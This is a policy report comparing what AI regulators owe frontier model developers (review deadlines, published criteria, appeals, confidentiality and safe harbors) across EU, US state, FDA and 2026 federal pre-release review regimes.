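# Reciprocal obligations between AI regulators and developers

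## What can a regulator owe the firms it regulates?

Regulation consists mostly of duties that firms owe to a public agency, such as applying for permission or reporting accidents, but in some fields the agency also owes the firms something. When a company asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug, it knows the date by which the agency aims to answer. By contrast, a company that gives the US government an unreleased AI model for testing may not know what the test is or when to expect an answer.

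In June 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which AI developers would let the government examine their most capable models before release. Officials finished the scheme in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in October, and outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the big companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left out open-source developers, who release their models for others to run and modify.

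A reciprocal obligation is a duty that a regulator accepts toward the firms it regulates, alongside the duties they owe it. Publishing yearly figures on an agency's reviews serves the public but does little for a firm waiting for a decision, so it is not a reciprocal obligation. Duties to firms and duties to the public can also conflict, since a firm may want the agency to keep confidential the test results that the public would most like to read.

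### Five kinds of obligation

Regulators' promises to firms fall roughly into five kinds.

- Time: the regulator promises to decide within a set period, the review clock. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies and wait, usually for thirty days, after which they may close the deal unless the agencies have asked for more information.
- Criteria: the regulator states its thresholds and standards in advance, so that a firm can predict whether the rules cover it and whether it will pass. US export control officials publish the encryption key lengths at which their rules begin to apply.
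- Process: the regulator gives written reasons and lets the firm appeal. A US agency that turns down a written application must ordinarily tell the applicant why.
- Protection: the regulator limits what it will do with what it learns. It may promise confidentiality, or offer a safe harbor, a rule that it will not penalize conduct meeting stated conditions, or will penalize it less. The US Environmental Protection Agency cuts penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations.
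- Capacity: the regulator keeps the staff and testing tools that its other promises require. The FDA pays many of its drug reviewers out of user fees, payments by applicants that fund the review of their products.

A review deadline has little effect without a default rule that determines what happens if the regulator misses it. The default can be to allow release, refuse it or extend the review. When the regulator is slow, the burden falls on the public if the default is release and on the firm if it is refusal. If the regulator can extend the review whenever it likes, the deadline gives the firm little more than an estimate of when the decision will come.

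A regulator can tell firms which models it will review without revealing how it will test them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, where for decades companies could work out their obligations from public thresholds while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants an equivalent for AI, so that a developer can predict before it finishes training a model whether the government will review it. The usual candidate for a public threshold is the amount of computation used in training, which American proposals have set at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the European Union's AI Act at 10²⁵. The advantage of this measure is that developers know the figure in advance, but they can also arrange their training to fall just below the threshold, or add dangerous abilities afterward with techniques that use little computation.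 De Mooy would therefore use any threshold as a first screen, follow it with tests of dangerous capabilities, and give officials authority to revise the criteria.

Capacity differs from the other obligations because a regulator, which does not set its own budget, often cannot provide it alone. If legislators set review deadlines but fund too few reviewers, the agency can only miss the deadlines or rush the reviews.

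### How firmly a promise binds

Any of the five can be strong or weak. Some are binding law. Congress wrote the merger waiting period into a statute, so companies can rely on it without depending on the agencies' goodwill. Others are formal goals that no one can enforce in court, such as the review times the FDA promises in its goals letter in return for user fees. Political promises are the weakest, since officials make them in a speech or press release and can withdraw them the same way.

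On a quick reading, Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, looks two-sided because it seems to provide criteria, time and protection. Agencies must design a framework in which a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model." If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms.

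The order's details undo much of what it offers developers. A classified benchmarking process sets the threshold for coverage. The thirty-day limit applies to the period of access, and the agencies have no duty to reach a decision within it. The order also creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer whose review overran would have no basis to sue.

The order does not bind developers either. Agencies may not read it as authority for mandatory licensing, so as far as the order goes, a developer could decline to take part and still release its model. De Mooy doubts that companies felt free to do so, and thinks the labs probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Such an arrangement can be formally voluntary but nearly compulsory in practice, while what the government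 offers in exchange remains unenforceable.

### What AI companies have promised since 2023

Most of this activity concerns frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them slightly differently in *Frontier AI Regulation*, as highly capable models, trained on broad data, that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They thought self-regulation was a good first step but probably not enough, and proposed that governments build three things: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and means of enforcement, possibly including licenses. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. So a government could not have safely promised in 2023 to publish criteria,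 because specialists could not yet write them.

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. Among other things, they agreed to test their systems before release with some help from independent experts, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and report publicly what their systems could and could not do. The administration said it was developing an executive order, would pursue legislation, and would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities." It made no promise to the companies about how it would handle the information they shared.

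That imbalance can fairly be defended, because the government was not making decisions about particular models in 2023 and so had no decision deadlines to meet or refusals to explain.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models. Four more joined later. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, meaning oversight of the company by its own board or by outsiders. Nine set conditions for halting deployment of a model, and eight for halting its development.

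*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the Seoul commitments with eight other laws, bills and proposals. The Seoul text is one of the two lightest in the comparison, probably because governments negotiated it with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Four developer duties recur across the nine texts: writing a safety framework, publishing it in some form, assessing the model's risks, and taking steps to reduce them. This list is weak evidence that regulators owe nothing under these texts, because CSIS set out to compare what developers must do.

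The most recent example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. The companies committed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee read the resulting reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that no one had announced a way to enforce it.

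In December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by the end of January 2027, when they aim to hold a first board-level review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates, all of which apply to the companies, and reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

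### Testing before release

The defense available in 2023 was weaker by 2026, because the government had begun to test individual models before the public could use them, a practice called pre-release review. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this testing. It is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements with CAISI when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in the spring of 2026. CAISI had completed more than forty assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, and developers sometimes gave it versions of their models with the safeguards turned down so that its staff could look for national security risks.

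CAISI cannot demand any of this. The Next Web's report on the new agreements described it as an office with fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority. Its testers depend on what the companies are willing to show them.

That dependence is the main reason to ask whether the government's own promises matter. They might affect both compliance, which is doing what the rules or the firm's own commitments require, and candor, which is telling the regulator what the firm could probably have hidden without getting caught. A developer can comply without being candid by delivering its model on the agreed day, with the safeguards on, but not mentioning odd behavior that its engineers noticed a month earlier. Handing over a version with the safeguards turned down is closer to candor, and a company could quietly stop giving that kind of help if it came to distrust the people receiving it.

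Those who want regulators bound by obligations fear arbitrary power. De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has thresholds, time limits and stated reasons, from discretion, which she says depends on relationships and too often on politics. Her example is the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's most capable models under an export control order in the summer of 2026, when customers learned without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they relied on. Firms without connections have the most to lose from discretion because they cannot negotiate privately for what the rules fail to give them. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that policy groups shared the technology companies' worries about secrecy.

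Opponents fear that a regulator bound by obligations to firms will let dangerous products through. One worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public; an agency that thinks of applicants as customers with deadlines may be partway there. A more specific objection is that a deadline can pass before a review is finished. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which critiques a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluation, observes that CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and that developers could ship once the deadline passed even if the evaluators had not finished. The requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new frontier model. Sexton argues in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessment.

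De Mooy wants almost exactly the rule that troubles the institute, a maximum review period with release as the default. She would also require officials who want to hold a model longer to name their legal authority and state their grounds. How much the two positions differ depends a good deal on staffing. If CAISI could finish nearly every review on time, the default would seldom apply and would do little harm to safety. Otherwise, developers might normally bring models to market by waiting for the review period to expire.

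## Which AI laws in force bind the regulator as well as the developer?

No AI law in force gives frontier developers the deadline De Mooy wants, after which they may release a model if the government has not objected. This is mainly because these laws do not make developers wait for permission. In Europe and California, a company writes safety documents, publishes them or files them with an agency, and releases its model. Officials can investigate or penalize the company afterward. Regulators have made more definite promises in test programs that shield participants from fines and in the FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI.

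California's SB 53 and Texas's AI law have applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not take effect until January 1, 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the power to enforce them began a year later, according to METR's comparison of frontier AI laws, updated in July 2026.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on companies that train one above its computing threshold. These companies must assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes steps companies can take to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

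Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a safety framework and, before putting a model on the European market, a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They should also let independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is similar in risk to one already assessed, and the code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. The AI Office, by contrast, is not required to approve or even answer the report by any date.

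In return, the AI Office told signatories that for the first year it would presume good faith if they had not yet carried out every commitment, and would work with them rather than treat them as violators. That promise ended in August 2026, and the remaining benefits are weaker. The Act obliges the Commission to consider code commitments when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but does not specify how much weight to give them. Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies outside the code may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The main advantage of signing is therefore fewer such requests, which the guidelines do not guarantee.

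The Act binds the Commission more firmly on procedure. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for severe, large-scale harm. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Trump's June order gives American frontier developers no comparable rights.

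The Act also gives companies a legal benefit for following harmonized standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a general-purpose model or a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, earns a presumption of conformity if it meets such a standard. Authorities must then treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This benefit is stronger than the one the code of practice offers, because a firm can learn before launch what will be enough to comply. However, it is available only once the standards are written, and the standards bodies missed their original deadline for the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules.

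Article 57 of the EU AI Act contains the Act's clearest safe harbor. It requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where a firm develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision and according to an agreed plan. If the firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine it for breaking the Act. If regulators responsible for other laws, such as data protection, actively helped supervise the test, they may not fine the firm under those laws either.

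The authorities must also use transparent and fair criteria to select sandbox participants and tell applicants their decision within three months. When a firm leaves, the authority must write a report that other regulators must count in the firm's favor. Member states must give the sandboxes enough resources to do this on time. The firm still has to pay for any damage it causes to third parties, and the authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce. These rules suit a company with one product to test, such as a diagnostic tool, better than a laboratory about to release a general-purpose model.

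### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months. All frontier developers, not just large ones, must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue a large developer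 for up to $1 million per violation.

The state owes much less, mostly confidentiality. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to the reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. Those reports, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

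These clauses help protect a company from competitors and the press, but they do little to protect it from lawsuits, since the act does not prevent the attorney general from using the company's own incident report against it. The office must review developers' incident reports, but it has no deadline for doing so and no duty to tell developers what it concluded.

SB 53 is more predictable about which models it covers than about quality. A company can usually work out before training whether the law will apply to its model. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer could tell in advance that a definition covered it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could check the answer. This is close to a duty to maintain published criteria, although the department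 owes its report to the legislature, which can ignore it. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law cannot easily keep up with the technology, and calls for agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards.

The act contains no state test for whether a framework is good enough. A developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and the attorney general can penalize it for falling short of them. The company can therefore predict the standard it will face, but every specific promise it adds increases its legal exposure, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise keeping the framework vague. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists choices that California still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials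 should sort incoming incident reports.

SB 53 also allows for a safe harbor against duplicate reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may, but need not, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules counts as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it follows them. Developers can rely more on a clause that bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how these companies manage catastrophic risk.

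California does not approve models, so its short list of obligations does not prove neglect. The same was true of the federal government in 2023. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected to its published criteria, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that adopted California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million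 for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls New York's and California's framework requirements identical, while METR reads New York's as more detailed. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations that might settle the matter. Those regulations can also add reporting duties, so developers cannot yet be sure what New York will require of them.

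New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. In return, the new office must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict access to the reports on internal use, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like its Californian counterpart, the office may accept equivalent federal reporting rules but does not have to. It must give a developer notice and a hearing before charging $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

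Large developers must also pay a share of the program's costs, which gives New York some of the capacity that regulators often lack. Drug companies get review-time goals in return for their user fees, but New York doesn't promise AI developers any particular service.

Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duties to write a framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the act. The auditor will check whether the company followed the procedures the law requires, not whether its models are safe. The company must give the auditor unredacted documents, though it may insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. Illinois also has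 the 72-hour reporting deadline and charges developers for the cost of running the program.

The engrossed Illinois bill, the version that the state Senate passed, requires the state's emergency management agency to designate equivalent federal rules (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). California and New York only allow their regulators to do so, which makes Illinois the closest of the three to a binding safe harbor. But the federal rules must also require independent audits as strict as the state's, and the White House accord of September 2026 is neither a law nor a regulation, so the agency seems to have nothing to designate for now.

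### Texas and Utah

Texas and Utah regulate mainly uses of AI rather than frontier models, and both give firms more protection than the three frontier laws do. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, enacted in 2025, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first notify the firm in writing and wait sixty days. If the firm fixes the violation within that period, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a recurrence, the attorney general may not sue.

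The act also has a defense for firms that discover their own violations. A firm can avoid liability if it found the problem through testing, including deliberate attempts to make its system misbehave, or through feedback from others. An internal review also counts if the firm substantially followed a recognized risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because the defense helps only firms that look for problems, it encourages them to do so more than the cure period does, which a firm can use even if it does nothing until the attorney general writes.

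Texas's sandbox lets a firm test an AI system for up to 36 months with some state rules waived. During the test, neither the attorney general nor other state agencies may punish the firm for breaking a waived rule, though the act's core prohibitions still apply. The firm must report every quarter on how the system performs and what its users say about it. The legislature wrote these terms into the statute, so applicants know roughly what the state will and will not do to them.

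Utah instead negotiates with firms individually. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign regulatory mitigation agreements that cover when a firm must compensate users, how long it has to fix a problem and what fines it faces. The National Law Review lists earlier agreements with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions.

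Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, lets the company's software renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, work that would ordinarily need a licensed clinician. In return, Doctronic accepts limits on the software. It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The agreement lasts twelve months, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing is also a party to it. The published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), still has "draft" in its heading, but OpenMinds, a health-industry information service, reports that the office signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it the following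 January.

Doctronic must follow its own safety plan and any further safeguards the office prescribes. It reports every month on how many renewals its software granted and refused, how often reviewing doctors agreed with its decisions, and what users complained about. It must also report any patient harm it learns of, tell users that they are dealing with AI, and protect patients' data as if it were a government agency. It may not advertise the agreement without permission, and it must cover the state's losses if someone brings a claim over its work.

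The state's main concession is to suspend some of its licensing rules. Only the licensing division gives up a power to act, because the agreement does not waive any remedies that patients, the public or other state bodies have against Doctronic. The office also promises to treat the firm's application as a protected record. If Doctronic fails in its duties, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to correct the failure. If the office judges the plan inadequate, the agreement lapses and the licensing division can pursue its usual penalties.

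All these terms are only weakly binding, because either side may end the agreement "at any time, and for any reason," and Doctronic's protection stops when the notice arrives. Announcing the deal, the head of the Utah Department of Commerce said the office gives companies "the certainty necessary" to develop their products. Doctronic knew which rules applied to it, but not how long the others would stay suspended.

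In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state medical board asked the office to use that power and suspend the program at once. The state refused the next day, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second phase, a doctor would review each renewal soon after the software issued it, and in the third, doctors would check only a random sample. Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before starting the next.

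In the same letter, the state emphasized its "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks. This offered the board reassurance, but it also showed how little the state had promised Doctronic. The state justified its refusal by citing the conditions it had set for Doctronic, so the firm benefited from having accepted strict ones.

In May the office published a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on a possible new requirement that the software have access to a patient's existing medical records. The memorandum compared the benefits with the information that prescribers across the US health system routinely have when they renew a prescription. The agreement did not require the office to give this explanation. Counted from an October 2025 signing, the agreement's term ended in October 2026 unless the parties extended it.

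### Medical devices that change after approval

The FDA has done the most to tell companies in advance how it will treat changes to an AI product. Ordinarily, a firm must file a new submission if it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule fits AI badly because a developer may want to retrain its software several times a year.

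In December 2022, Congress allowed firms to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on these plans for AI software describes three parts. The firm lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one and what results would count as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorizes both, the firm can make the listed changes without another application.

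In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA used the example of software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. Its maker might plan to retrain it on new hospital data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. An authorized plan would let the firm release the retrained software only if it passed the agreed tests. Using the software on a different group of patients could require a new submission if the plan did not mention them.

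Under this arrangement, the FDA can examine the firm's testing method before the firm has a finished update it is eager to sell. The firm gets a decision on future versions within the same review period as the device itself. If the agency refuses, the firm can ask for the scientific reasons and have a more senior official review the decision within a fixed time. However, the FDA will not examine each new version before patients encounter it, so a poor test in the plan could let through a series of bad updates. The FDA can reduce this risk by rejecting plans that are too broad.

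In 2017 the FDA started a more ambitious pilot, software precertification (Pre-Cert), with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Verily. The agency planned to assess the company instead of each product. A firm that proved it had a good record of building and monitoring software would be able to launch lower-risk products with a shorter review or none.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and reported that it could not practically implement the approach under its existing legal powers and that a new approach would need new legislation. Congress had required the agency to judge devices, and the agency could not exempt trusted companies on its own authority. Senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had questioned the program's legal basis while it was running. The agency also had few suitable products on which to test the method.

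Congress authorized change control plans three months later, though for a narrower purpose. The FDA still reviews each device, and it exempts later changes from further review only if it has already considered them. The contrast with Pre-Cert matters for AI regulators because an agency cannot commit to skipping a step that its legislature requires. An AI agency without a statute of its own might struggle to guarantee the leniency it promises developers.

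The table compares these regimes on the five kinds of obligation. "None" means that the regulator has made no specific promise of that kind to firms.

| Regime | Time | Criteria | Process | Protection | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | None for answering model reports | Computing threshold, with exceptions; standards, once written | Hearing before a fine; court review | Code commitments count when the Commission sets fines | None |
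| EU sandboxes | Decision on applications within three months | Transparent selection rules; agreed plan | Exit report that other regulators must take into account | No fines for firms that follow the plan in good faith | States must provide enough resources |
| California SB 53 | None | Computing and revenue thresholds; yearly advice on updating them | Penalties only through a court | Confidential reports; state may accept federal reporting rules | None |
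| New York RAISE (from January 2027) | None | Same thresholds; office may add reporting duties | Hearing before daily fines | Confidential reports; state may accept federal reporting rules | Developers' fees fund the office |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | None | Same thresholds | Hearing before daily fines | Confidential reports and full audits; state must accept equivalent federal rules | Developers' fees fund the program |
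| Texas | None | Recognized risk frameworks | Written notice before a lawsuit | Sixty days to cure; defense for self-discovered violations; sandbox | None |
| Utah's Doctronic agreement | Twelve-month term, which either side can cut short | Safety plan and tests for each phase | Chance to propose a remedy | Licensing division suspends some rules | None |
| FDA change control plans | Same review clock as the device | Permitted changes and tests, agreed in advance | Reasons and senior review after a refusal | No new application for changes within the plan | User fees |

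## What happened when the US reviewed AI models without public rules?

In the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Officials had not finished writing the scheme for reviewing such models. Both companies complied, although the government had not promised them a deadline for its decision, a published test or a way to appeal.

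In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The announcement set off the process that led to Trump's June order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

### The canceled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on May 21. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American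 developers and give China the lead. Trump gave reporters a similar reason, saying he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead.

Others around the president wanted more scrutiny. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than sixty allies had urged the president to require testing of advanced models.

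The leaked draft provided for a 90-day window before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that the window had a real drawback, since a lab that took part would ship later than one that did not. They also questioned whether CAISI had the staff to do the reviews, and cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had pointed to a three-month span in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would have about six reviews under way at any time if each took the full 90 days, or about two if each took 30.

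Trump signed a revised order on June 2 that cut the period from 90 days to at most 30. The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the 90 days seem to have covered the whole wait before public release. The 30 days run only until the developer shares its model with "other trusted partners," such as companies that operate critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long the model can stay with those partners before public release.

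Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and then decides which models are covered. The test is only for hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company may never learn why its model was covered.

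The order also left the term "covered frontier model" undefined and relied on money that agencies already had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. According to the briefing, the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if the review was too short to find the risks. Agencies had until August 1 to write the definition and the framework, and the government intervened on three models before then.

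### Anthropic's shutdown and OpenAI's delay

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls ordinarily restrict what companies may send or sell to foreigners, but Anthropic had to end public access to both models, including for American customers. The order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only one section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

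De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days, which would mean it ended around July 1. The Center for American Progress criticizes the controls at length but does not explain how they ended. Developers hoping to avoid the same treatment would want to know whether Anthropic changed its models, Anthropic accepted new conditions, or officials changed their minds.

The controls may have been justified. The think tank, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that another president might have done the same to Mythos, and that the executive branch may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model. It is suspicious because of the government's earlier dealings with Anthropic. Since February the Defense Department had been fighting the company over a contract for classified work, and the administration was in court defending its attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Because the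 government published neither criteria nor reasons, outsiders had little way to tell whether it was acting on security concerns or a grudge.

Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-5.6. On June 26, it announced that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. It said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

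The twelve-day wait was well within the order's 30 days and far shorter than the draft's 90, so a review deadline would have done little for OpenAI. Published criteria would have helped more, because a company can plan around a delay it expects. OpenAI could not have learned from any public rule that officials would object to an open launch, what evidence would satisfy them, or which official could give final approval.

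### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by August 1, as the order required. An official confirmed that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

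Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process. Publishing tests of hacking ability could show attackers which techniques worry the government, and could let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

These reasons apply to the tests, but much less to the framework. The order does not tell agencies to classify the framework. The framework is supposed to set terms for voluntary cooperation, such as how a developer asks whether its model is covered and how the government protects a model it has borrowed. Officials could probably have published those terms while keeping the tests secret, much as De Mooy recommends.

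Secrecy hurts small developers more than large ones, most of which had read the rules by September. A small lab can ask the government whether its model is covered, but the order sets no deadline for an answer. Frazier and Rozenshtein favored the order but saw another risk in letting officials help choose the trusted partners under a classified benchmark. The government could pick winners, and firms outside the group might be less prepared for new kinds of attack.

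Open-source developers cannot take a model back once other people have downloaded it. Anthropic could shut its models down, and OpenAI could limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners, because each company controlled access to its models. If the government objected to an open model after release, the developer would have no good way to comply. The developer needs to know what the government would object to before publishing, but cannot find out because the framework is secret.

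By early September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, Stan reported, and several senators had written to the administration for details. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the records, amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

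The government answered the suit quickly, with 132 pages. They revealed the framework only "very partly," according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry. The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Despite this, it later declined to produce key documents in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government may have had a legal ground for refusing, since the Freedom of Information Act exempts classified records. The framework was apparently still unpublished in early December.

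In October, Conner asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If so, a company that had agreed to let another country's testers examine its models might have to break that agreement to comply. A developer without access to the framework could not find out whether it contains such a restriction.

### Licensing without a law?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built a licensing system without asking Congress. In its view, officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and the June controls showed other companies the consequences of refusing. The article, also by Conner, notes that Trump had repealed President Biden's 2023 AI order as a threat to innovation, and argues that Biden's requirements for AI companies were small compared with what Trump's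 administration later built.

In its defense, the administration can point to the order's clause against licensing and to the fact that OpenAI agreed to a request.

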